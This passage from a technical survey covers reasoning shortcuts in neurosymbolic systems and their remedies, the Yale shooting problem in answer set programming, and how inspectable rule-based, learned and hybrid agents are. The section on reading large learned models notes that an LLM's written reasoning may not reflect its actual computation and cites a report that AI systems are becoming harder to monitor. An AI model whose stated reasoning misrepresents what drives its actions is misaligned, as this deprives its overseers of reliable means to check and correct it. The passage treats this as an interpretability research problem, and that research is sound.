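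Some shortcuts arise when a network predicts that as few things as possible are true. Suppose a network is trained mainly on the rule that whenever the stove is on, a person must be in the kitchen. If it never predicts that the stove is on, it will never break the rule, and so may never learn to recognise a person. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls this a constraint satisfaction shortcut.

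Marra and colleagues give an example in which a network is given images of three digits and trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0. If the training data cover all such sums and the network always reads the same digit in the same way, the only other possibility is the correct reading, because its reading of 9 must be nine times its reading of 1 and can't be larger than 9. A single labelled image of a 1 would then be enough to rule out the all-zeros reading.

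The problem is worse when the system learns the rules as well as the symbols. In another of Marconato and colleagues' examples, a system has to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd (1) or even (0). Its training data contain every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. The system could learn to read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and then subtract the second from the first. Both the symbols and the rule are wrong, but together they give the right answer for all the training data, so neither error shows until the system sees a case like 2 followed by 3, for which it gives −1. Labels for the digits would correct the symbols but might leave the rule wrong.

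In KAT, the agent learned new axioms from symbols that the simulator supplied. An agent that instead learned its axioms from camera images, using symbols it had also learned from the outcomes, could make this kind of double error. LLMs can make a similar error. Marconato and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which LLMs wrote both the symbols and the programs for a task, and reached high accuracy with symbols that did not match their names.

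### When the answers settle the meaning

Shortcuts are impossible if every answer has only one explanation. Take two yes-or-no symbols, A and B, each worth 1 or 0. If the answer is 2A + B, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a network that always gets the answer right must have both symbols right. But three of the combinations give the same answer if the rule is "A or B", as in the driving example. Most useful rules are like this, because rules are often meant to treat different situations alike.

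Whether a network learns the right meanings also depends on its training examples. Suppose it learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5. There are ten ways to read the first pair and six ways to read the second, so 60 readings fit. One wrong reading takes 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Marconato and colleagues show that two more examples are enough to eliminate all the wrong readings. The first, 5 + 5 = 10, forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. The second, 3 + 5 = 8, then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

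This works because the network reads each image separately and always in the same way. For networks like that, we can test a rule by applying it to two copies of each value and checking whether every value gives a different answer. Addition passes, since two 0s make 0, two 1s make 2, and so on. With enough examples, a network that gets the sums right will probably get the digits right too. The rule "are these two bits different?" fails, because two 0s and two 1s both give "no", and a network can swap 0 and 1 without giving a wrong answer. If a single network reads both bits at once and doesn't have to treat them separately or in the same way, 16 mappings fit this rule and 15 of them are wrong.

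Marconato and colleagues also show more generally that, for probabilistic methods, if no wrong mapping of this fixed kind fits the data, then any network that fits the data perfectly assigns the right symbols. This result covers only situations in the data, so a network trained without examples of a pedestrian and a red light together may still assign the wrong symbols to that combination.

A designer can check for shortcuts before training the network. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use an answer set program to determine whether the constraints allow only the intended mapping. Finding one wrong mapping proves that a shortcut exists, but proving that there are none can take exponential time. Another tool, countrss, estimates how many shortcuts there are, but it assumes that the network processes the parts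 of the input separately. Both tools show whether a network could learn a shortcut, so someone still has to test the trained network to find out whether it did.

### Remedies and what they cost

Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy. In the driving example, labelling pictures that contain only a red light or only a pedestrian cuts the 27 mappings to 3. The network could still misclassify pictures that contain both, so people would have to label some of those as well. Ten yes-or-no symbols have 1,024 combinations, and in the worst case all of them need labels.

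Image models can save labelling work, but they introduce their own mistakes. Studies from 2025 found that such models misidentified some basic visual concepts, though newer ones probably do better. Another way to save work is to label a few typical examples of each symbol and have the network classify new pictures by their similarity to those examples. This depends on the network having similar internal representations for pictures of the same thing.

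Training on several tasks at once can partly replace labels. If the driving system trained on the ambulance rules as well as the ordinary ones, only 4 of the 27 mappings would fit. Adding a third task that depended only on the light, such as predicting whether the cross traffic has to wait, would leave only the correct mapping. But someone has to provide correct answers for every task, and the tasks have to complement each other.

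For the two digit sums, 15 of the 60 readings still fit if the network must also tell which digit in each pair is larger. If it must give the product instead, four fit, because swapping 4 and 5, or 2 and 3, changes neither the sums nor the products. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product and write that only the correct reading then remains, which is not quite true of their two examples. Asking for both the product and the larger digit would leave only the correct reading.

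Adding constraints to the rules requires no extra labels, but someone has to find a suitable constraint. For the driving system, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. If there is a pedestrian at a green light, a network that labels the pedestrian as a red light will then break this rule. This makes the shortcut harder to learn, but a flexible network could still use it without breaking the rule by not reporting the green light in those pictures.

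Takemura and colleagues automate the search for constraints. Their method adds them until only the intended mapping is left, which takes at most as many rounds as there were wrong mappings. Finding the smallest set of constraints that achieves this is NP-hard. The added constraints must also be true, and some tasks allow none. For example, any constraint added to ordinary addition would change what addition is.

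A designer can also restrict each network's input. If one network received only the traffic lights and another only the people, each would have to identify its own part correctly, and only the right mapping would remain. But someone must first locate the lights and people in the picture, and a detector for that also needs labels. Other methods require the network to reconstruct the picture from its symbols, which makes it less likely to use one symbol for two different things. Reconstruction works for digits but is very hard for street scenes, and it does not prevent a network from swapping two names.

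After training, a reviewer can correct a simple swap by swapping the names back, but only one of the 26 wrong driving mappings is a simple swap. If the network has merged two things into one symbol, renaming the symbol cannot separate them.

Results on simple tasks have not carried over to driving. Marconato and colleagues list five remedies that prevented all shortcuts on digit-sum tasks, including labels, learning several tasks at once, and redrawing the image. None of the four remedies that researchers have tried on the driving dataset BDD-OIA prevented all shortcuts, even though two of them, labels and typical examples, had done so on the digit tasks.

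### Flagging symbols that may be wrong

If a designer can't eliminate the shortcuts, the system can warn people which symbols not to trust. A method called bears trains several networks that all choose the right actions, while rewarding them for disagreeing about the symbols. One network may report a pedestrian as a red light, and another may do the reverse. Averaging their predictions then gives low confidence for both symbols, but high confidence for green lights if all the networks agree on those.

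This needs no labels, and 5 to 10 networks are usually enough, but training them takes more computation than training one. A newer method, NeSyDM, gets similar or better results with a single, more complex network. The warnings can also save labelling work, because people can label the pictures with the least certain predictions. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

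The rest of the agent has to track how uncertain symbols depend on each other. Suppose half the networks output only "pedestrian" and half output only "red light". Either output means the car should stop. But if the agent stores just "pedestrian, 50%" and "red light, 50%" and treats these as independent, it will calculate a 25% chance that neither is present and the car may go. To avoid this error, it needs to store the probability of each combination. Marra and colleagues point out that the designer chooses whether to assume independence, and that several hybrid languages can represent symbols that depend on each other.

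Sridharan's robot and KAT would lose the warning in a simpler way, because their rules treat uncertain inputs as certain facts. Such an agent would need to record the uncertainty separately, where someone reading the explanation could find it.

### Checking each symbol

Marra and colleagues write that hybrids can typically count as interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. An explanation from such a system is faithful to the symbolic reasoning but does not show how the network produced its symbols. For that, a reviewer needs other methods, such as tracing which parts of the network contribute to an output.

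A reviewer can judge the first condition by reading the program, but must run tests to judge the second. The right tests depend on where each symbol comes from, as in these examples for a household agent.

| Symbol | Possible source | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The fridge is open | Door sensor | Open and close the door |
| This object is a cup | Network trained on labelled pictures | Try it on labelled pictures from this home |
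| The human will pick up the cereal | Trees trained on recorded actions | Compare it with what the human does next |
| The human is asleep | Network trained only on when to stay out of the bedroom | Try it on people who are awake but want privacy |

KAT's forecasts of the human's actions are fairly safe, because the agent finds out at the next step whether each one was right. The last symbol in the table is the risky one. If the agent should stay out whenever someone is asleep or getting dressed, it can confuse the two for years without acting wrongly. If the family then adds an exception that lets the agent come in to wake someone who has overslept, it could walk in on a person who is getting dressed.

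## Hybrids compared with rules alone and learned models alone

Suppose a household agent throws away a birthday cake left on the counter overnight. In a rules-only agent, the cause may be a default that food left out overnight is spoiled, with no exception for cakes. If a single large neural network turns camera images into actions, the cause is somewhere among its millions of adjustable numbers. In a hybrid, the rule may be wrong, or a learned model may have mistaken the cake for something else. In all three cases, a reviewer wants to trace the decision, predict what else the agent will throw away, find the cause, and know what a correction will do.

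### Three axioms and an unwanted story

A reviewer can read all of a program made only of rules and may still fail to predict what it will do. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that people can misjudge what follows from even a few lines of rules they wrote themselves. Their example became known as the Yale shooting problem.

A gun is unloaded and a man called Fred is alive. Somebody loads the gun, waits a moment and fires it at Fred. The axioms are:

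- Loading the gun makes it loaded.
- If the gun is loaded when somebody fires it at Fred, he dies.
- Things normally stay as they are.

Anyone who reads these axioms concludes that Fred dies, but the last axiom causes a problem. A non-monotonic logic such as McCarthy's circumscription applies it by allowing only as many exceptions as the facts require, where an exception is any change from one moment to the next, and two different sequences of events meet this requirement.

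| | Expected story | Unwanted story |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Gun becomes loaded | Gun becomes loaded |
| Waiting | Nothing changes | Gun becomes unloaded |
| Firing | Fred dies | Nothing changes |

Each story has two exceptions, and removing either one would cause a contradiction. The logic therefore provides no basis for preferring the expected story, and it supports only the weaker conclusion that Fred died or the gun became unloaded by itself. Hanks and McDermott found the same problem in each of the logics they used, however they represented time. They concluded that these logics were inherently incapable of this kind of default reasoning.

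The unwanted story comes from using an axiom backwards. In classical logic, "if the gun is loaded, Fred dies" also means "if Fred survives, the gun was not loaded". A reasoner can start by assuming that Fred stays alive, since things normally stay as they are, and infer that the gun became unloaded during the wait.

The repair is to write the effect of firing as a causal law, which works in one direction only, from the loaded gun to Fred's death. ASP rules already behave this way, because a solver uses them to derive the head from the body and never to derive that the body is false. Here is the story in ASP, to which we add the two inertia rules from the household program:

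```
holds(alive, 0).    -holds(loaded, 0).
occurs(load, 0).    occurs(wait, 1).    occurs(shoot, 2).
holds(loaded, I+1) if occurs(load, I).
-holds(alive, I+1) if occurs(shoot, I), holds(loaded, I).
```

This program has one answer set, in which Fred is dead at step 3. In the unwanted story, the gun is unloaded at step 2, so some rule would have to derive -holds(loaded, 2). Only the second inertia rule could do this, and it requires the gun to be unloaded at step 1, just after somebody loaded it. No rule can therefore derive -holds(loaded, 2), so it cannot appear in an answer set.

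Gelfond and Lifschitz, who also defined stable models, were among several researchers who proposed repairs within a few years. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* cites other repairs by Baker, Haugh and Kautz.

A designer can easily undo the repair, because the causal law sounds almost the same in English as a constraint that Fred cannot be alive just after somebody fires a loaded gun at him. Suppose the designer uses the constraint instead, and adds consistency-restoring rules that let the agent assume an unexplained change only when the program would otherwise be inconsistent. The program now needs one such assumption, which can be about either Fred or the gun, so the unwanted story returns.

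### Working out what the rules imply

A designer can now run a solver on the shooting story to see whether Fred dies. Running a program is usually a better way to predict its conclusions than reading it, particularly when it contains inertia rules. A program is guaranteed to have a single answer set if no atom depends on itself through a "not". Inertia rules break this condition because the gun stays loaded if the program does not derive that it is unloaded, and stays unloaded if the program does not derive that it is loaded. The shooting program still has only one answer set, but that depends on its facts.

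Some programs are also hard for a solver. The faulty household program had two answer sets for one missing cookbook, so for 20 missing cookbooks it has 2^20, or 1,048,576. The solver can check whether a conclusion is true in all of them without listing them, by looking for one answer set that lacks the conclusion. If it finds one, anyone can check it quickly. If there isn't one, the solver has to rule out every candidate, which can take exponential time. Deciding whether an atom is true in at least one answer set is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is true in every answer set is coNP-complete. Both become harder if rules can have "or" in the head, because checking even one candidate can then take exponential time.

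These are worst cases, and KAT's solver planned 20 steps in less than half a second. Tests of a large neural network cover only the cases that somebody tried, but a reviewer can use a solver to check many situations at once. For example, they can leave the facts about the home unspecified and search for any situation in which the agent would throw away a cake. If the solver finds no answer set, no such situation exists among the roughly one trillion that 40 yes-or-no facts allow.

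### Rule bases that outgrow their authors

The people who write a small program usually know why each rule is there, but later maintainers may not. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) recounts that in 1983 William Clancey questioned whether the if-then rules in MYCIN, an early medical program, recorded expert knowledge well enough for people other than their author to change them or teach from them. A household agent might have a rule against putting honey in a baby's food. Anyone can follow that rule, but it doesn't include the reason, so a new designer can't tell whether it should also cover honey in a baked cake.

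In the 1980s, Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule program called XCON to configure customers' computers. XCON grew to thousands of rules, which the company had to keep revising as it released new products. A person could read any one of those rules, but that did little to help them predict how a new rule would interact with the rest.

Cyc, which also began in the 1980s, was a more ambitious attempt to write down common sense by hand. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, cites it as evidence that experts cannot hand-build a symbolic system that covers as many subjects as an LLM. Yang gives no figures for the cost of maintaining Cyc, so the example is better evidence about scope than about upkeep. A hybrid agent needs fewer rules than Cyc because learned models do the perception and some of the prediction, but its designers still have to maintain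 those rules and keep the learned models up to date.

### Learned models that people can read

People can read some learned models without special tools, including KAT's fast-and-frugal trees, but larger trees can be hard to understand. Researchers trained decision trees to classify chess endgames, using carefully chosen features of the board. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) note in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that chess experts had difficulty understanding the trees because they were so complex.

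A small decision tree has most of the advantages of a small rule program. A reviewer can trace a prediction to a branch, predict the output for a new case, and see which answer to the tree's questions led to a mistake. The effects of a correction are easy to foresee if the reviewer edits the tree by hand, but retraining can replace every question in it.

Yang also cites Cynthia Rudin, who argues for models that people can read in full, and later work in which a readable model for one subject outperformed its rivals. If a readable model does a job well enough, there is little reason to use an opaque one, whether or not the rest of the agent consists of rules. However, an agent still needs a large network to recognise a cake in a camera image.

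### Reading a large learned model

An LLM agent usually writes out its reasoning before it acts, and this text is the easiest part of the agent to inspect. If it wrote "this cake has been out all night, so it is spoiled", a reviewer would have a good idea of what to check. A second AI model can also read the text as the agent works and flag problems.

However, an LLM's written reasoning may not be the real reason for its answer. A solver's conclusion follows from the rules and facts in its justification, but an LLM's answer is not tied to its written steps in this way. A reviewer can test whether a step mattered by changing it, such as from "out all night" to "out for ten minutes", and letting the LLM continue. If it still throws the cake away, the step probably didn't matter. Yang cites several studies in which written reasoning did not faithfully reflect the computation behind it, and adds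 that a reader can reject a bad output but cannot trace it to the part of the network responsible. Reading an agent's reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

The other approach is to analyse the computation itself. Researchers have found parts of language models that specialise in certain kinds of grammatical information, and others that work like a store of facts, some of which they have edited. More recent methods look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a concept. A feature is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. They then work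 out what each feature means. Circuit tracing follows the features from input to output and produces a graph of how they contributed to one answer.

With these tools, a researcher might find that a "spoiled food" feature was active when the agent saw the cake, and that suppressing it would have saved the cake. Someone looking only at the raw numbers would learn much less. But somebody still has to test whether the feature means what its label suggests, as with a symbol in a rule program.

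Networks are also hard to read neuron by neuron for a mathematical reason. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with d. LLMs use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Forcing every direction to have a single meaning would make the network easier to read, but according to Yang it would sharply reduce the number of concepts the network could represent.

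Even a good description of a learned model's computation may not help to correct it. Yang cites a 2026 study by Sanjay Basu and colleagues, who found a large gap between what language models represented internally and what they output. Interventions based on several analysis tools did not reliably close that gap. Other methods can change one type of behaviour but need labelled examples of it, and the most detailed tools require too much computation to run inside a deployed model. Yang is a critic of these methods and is arguing for an alternative, but the account still identifies an important difference from a rule program, in which the line that explains a mistake is usually also the line to edit.

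### How well people use rules

People who argue about readable rules assume that readers will understand them. To test this, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the definition of a grandparent, the father or mother of a person's father or mother, as a problem in an invented branch of chemistry. An ILP program called Metagol learned four rules from examples. The researchers then tested how well 43 cognitive science students, who knew logic and the programming language Prolog, understood the rules.

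Half the students saw only the examples at first and tried to find the rules themselves. Only one of the 22 succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw Metagol's rules, their average rose to 5.24. Some of that gain could have come from practice, because the two tests had the same structure. But students who saw the rules before taking any test averaged 4.33, so the rules probably account for most of the gain.

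In another experiment, 78 students answered questions about four small programs that defined family relations. Some versions used familiar words such as "father", and others used meaningless names such as "q1". Familiar names made the programs easier to understand, and students who worked out what a program meant also scored higher. A solver ignores names, as Wentworth points out, but they can help readers a great deal, which is why a misleading name can do so much damage.

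Short programs were not always easy. The students had the most trouble with a four-line definition of an ancestor. The definition refers to itself, since a person's ancestors are their parents and their parents' ancestors. Fewer than half named it correctly. Inertia rules have a similar structure, because the agent applies them again to their own conclusions at each step.

The layout of rules also affects how well people can use them. Muggleton and colleagues summarise earlier studies, including one by Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in which people used decision tables more accurately and quickly than trees or lists of rules. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared decision lists, in which a rule applies only if all the rules above it have failed, with decision sets, in which each rule can be read separately. People described a category three times as accurately with a decision set.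 A default rule is somewhat like a decision list, because the reader has to check other rules for exceptions before applying it. These results suggest that rules with many exceptions may be harder to use than their length implies.

### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues found that accurate rules can do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands so that people could not rely on experience. A computer learned a winning strategy, which the researchers turned into explanations with text and pictures. They selected 58 people recruited online whose scores before training were close to average. All 58 practised on nine positions and learned which moves were right, but only half also saw the explanations. They were then tested on positions that the player could win in one, two or three moves.

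In noughts and crosses, a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one pair, so you can complete the other. The rule for winning in three moves is to make one pair, let your opponent block it, and then apply the two-move rule.

| Position | Effect of the explanations |
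|---|---|
| Win in one move | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Better than practice alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues propose that a rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move is to make a winning move, so it saves no effort. The rule for winning in three moves is too long. It has seven clauses when written out in full, but the online participants' descriptions of their strategies rarely covered more than two.

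They support this with a formula for the number of possible programs with n rules, m^n × p^((1+j)n), where m is the number of rule templates, p is the number of predicates and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. For this game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so the formula simplifies to 32^n. There are 1,024 possible programs with two rules, about a million with four, and 34 billion with seven. On this view, learners search among the possible rules, and the search soon becomes too large.

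That explanation is plausible but not well tested. The researchers estimated the limits from the same experiment, and only one strategy exceeded them. The three-move positions also differ from the others in more than the length of the rule. Explanations had no consistent effect in three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, perhaps because many of the adults already played well and the school pupils had too much to take in. Still, the finding that a correct explanation can make people perform worse is a good reason to test explanations on people as well as checking their accuracy.

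### Grouping details and leaving them out

Saribatur and colleagues tested their two ways of shortening a justification, merging details and removing them, on people they recruited online. Participants learned to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations from an answer set program, then classified six new cases without explanations. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

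| Explanations | People | Accuracy compared with full explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | |
| Details merged | 19 | Higher (p = 0.009) |
| Details removed | 15 | No significant difference |
| Details merged and removed | 44 | Higher (p = 0.016) |

Saribatur and colleagues report a sample size of 99, but their group sizes and their gender figures each add up to 97. The evidence for a difference in accuracy is fairly weak, since the overall difference among the four groups only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The p-values in the table also appear to be uncorrected, and a strict correction for the six possible comparisons between groups would require p to be below about 0.008.

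The evidence for speed is somewhat stronger. People whose explanations had details both removed and merged answered faster than those given full explanations (p = 0.018) or explanations with merged details alone (p = 0.017). Saribatur and colleagues conclude that removing details saves effort, which is a reasonable reading of the second comparison because those groups differed only in removal. But they report no significant time saving for removal alone, and that group had only 15 people, so the study could easily have missed one.

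None of the changes had a significant effect on people's confidence, and people did not find the shorter explanations more useful. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 when they were right and 69 when they were wrong. All groups were better at recognising members of a category than non-members, with 82% and 70% accuracy. Similarly, a reviewer who has learned when an agent throws food away may be worse at judging when it won't.

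The experiment could not measure how often simplified explanations fail on new cases, because Saribatur and colleagues used all the cases in each category, including the six in the test, to decide which details were irrelevant. The simplified rules were therefore certain to work on those six. In a real home, nobody knows in advance which cases will come up.

All three groups of researchers measured how well people could apply rules to new cases, which is only one part of inspection. They did not ask anyone to find a faulty rule or predict the effect of an edit. The rules that participants saw had no default negation, so these studies provide little evidence about how well people handle conclusions they may have to withdraw when they learn something new. An earlier study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), which Muggleton and colleagues also summarise, is closer to the questions people ask KAT.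 Participants understood a system better when they were told why it did something than when they were told why it did not do something else.

### Symbolic steps as checkpoints

The best argument for hybrids is that a person doesn't need to read the whole system. Yang proposes that a model should have several checkpoints between input and output. Each checkpoint must hold something people can understand without special tools, and changing its value must change the steps that depend on it. The steps between checkpoints can remain opaque. In Yang's example, a customer-service agent works out a refund, and a person or program can check and correct the amount before the company pays it.

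In the hybrid household agent, the checkpoint might be an atom such as leftovers(item7), which a neural network produces from a camera image. The agent then applies a rule to throw away leftovers that have been out overnight. To find out why it threw away the cake, a reviewer compares the atom with the image. If item7 is the cake, the network mislabeled it, but if the label is right, the reviewer checks the rules. This comparison narrows the search to either the network or the rules, and neither step requires the reviewer to understand how the network works.

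A checkpoint also lets the reviewer delete the atom, run the solver again, and see whether the agent would have left the item alone. Changing a sentence in an LLM's written reasoning may or may not affect the result, but the hybrid's rules depend on the atom by design, so the second run shows exactly what difference it made.

Yang argues that several checkpoints are necessary because one often cannot show which part of a long computation went wrong. But making everything readable would lose the advantages of superposition. No experiment supports this design argument, and Yang acknowledges that most existing hybrids use small networks on narrow tasks.

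Connecting a network to rules also creates new places for errors, because the network has to use the symbols that the designer provided. Suppose it can label items only as "fresh ingredients", "leftovers" or "rubbish". It may represent birthday cakes quite differently from yesterday's pasta, but it still has to call both of them leftovers. That label is the best one available, and the rule is sensible for most leftovers. A reviewer who checks the network and the rules separately could therefore pass both, because the fault is in the list of symbols.

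A system can also meet one of Yang's two conditions without meeting the other. In the driving example, a network could report pedestrians as red lights and still choose the right action. Deleting the red_light atom would make the car go, as the rules imply, so the checkpoint would pass a test of cause and effect even though red_light was the wrong name for what the network had detected. A reviewer therefore has to compare the symbol with the scene as well as change its value.

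Correcting the rules can also require changing the learned network. If the designer adds the symbol "birthday cake" and a rule to keep such cakes, the effect of the rule is easy to work out. But somebody also has to train the network to use the new label, and the network might start labeling quiches as birthday cakes. The agent would then keep spoiled quiches, although nobody had changed any rule about quiches.

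For the cake, the three kinds of agent compare as follows.

| Task | Rules alone | Large network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the decision | Back to the recorded facts | Written reasoning or features, either of which may be incomplete | Back to the network's label |
| Predict other decisions | Run the solver, on many situations at once if necessary | Try examples | Run the solver for given labels, and try examples to test the labels |
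| Find the cause | Check facts, rules and missing exceptions | No fixed set of parts to check | Compare the label with the image, then check the list of symbols and the rules |
| Foresee a correction | Work through the edit, then compare answer sets | Retrain and test again | Depends on which part changes |

Rules alone look best in this table because someone has already done the difficult work of recording the facts. An agent isn't much use in a kitchen if a person has to tell it that an item is a cake. Where reliable sensors or databases can supply the facts, as with opening hours or stock levels, a program without a neural network would usually be easier to inspect than a hybrid. Where they can't, the fair comparison is between a hybrid and a network that does everything, and the hybrid makes it easier to trace decisions and find the cause of errors. That advantage shrinks as the network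 takes over more of the decision. If the network's only output were throw_away(item7), the trace would contain one readable step and explain almost nothing.

### What surveys of hybrids have found

Many hybrids lack the readable checkpoints that Yang's argument requires. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) sorted 191 studies into five levels of explainability, based on whether a person could read what passed between the neural and symbolic parts and understand how the system reached its decisions. They put 74 studies in the lowest level, 110 in the next, and only seven in the top three. In the lowest level, what passes between the parts is often a list of numbers that no one can read directly. They conclude that the gains in explainability from combining the two approaches are "less evident than imagined".

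The count depends on the survey's strict standards. The survey puts one system in the lowest level, even though it reasoned with explicit logical rules, because an opaque network supplied the concepts. Someone who cares mainly about finding errors might rate such a system higher, because its rules would still help narrow the search. Still, the survey is a good reason not to assume that a hybrid is readable. Unlike KAT and NeurASP, many hybrids do not pass named atoms to their rules.

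There is also little evidence from people on whether hybrids are easier to inspect. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviewed 273 studies of symbolic methods for explaining or constraining deep neural networks, 123 of them hybrids. Researchers who built hybrids reported that the systems' reasoning was easier to trace, but studies with human participants were scarce and evaluation methods varied widely. KAT's explanation scores come from comparing its answers with its own records, not from tests with people. To help show such gaps, *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, marks whether the evidence in each of 152 papers is a measurement, a formal result or only a claim.

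The choice of test can also favour hybrids. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, found that researchers often evaluate a new method on artificial data or toy tasks designed around its features. Delvecchio et al. consider such tests unsuitable for comparisons. A household simulator that reports the position of every object also favours hybrids, because they no longer have to locate the objects themselves, which is the step where they are hardest to inspect.

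The human studies by Muggleton, Ai, Saribatur and their colleagues all used explanations from rules, so they cannot show whether a hybrid is easier to audit than the alternatives. A direct test would give auditors a rules-only agent, a learned-only agent and a hybrid that do the same household job equally well. The experimenters would plant the same number of faults in each, including some wrong labels and missing symbols in the hybrid. They would measure how many faults the auditors found, how long they took, and how well they predicted what each agent would do after a repair. The rules-only agent would need a person or a sensor to supply its facts, and the experimenters would have to count that work too.
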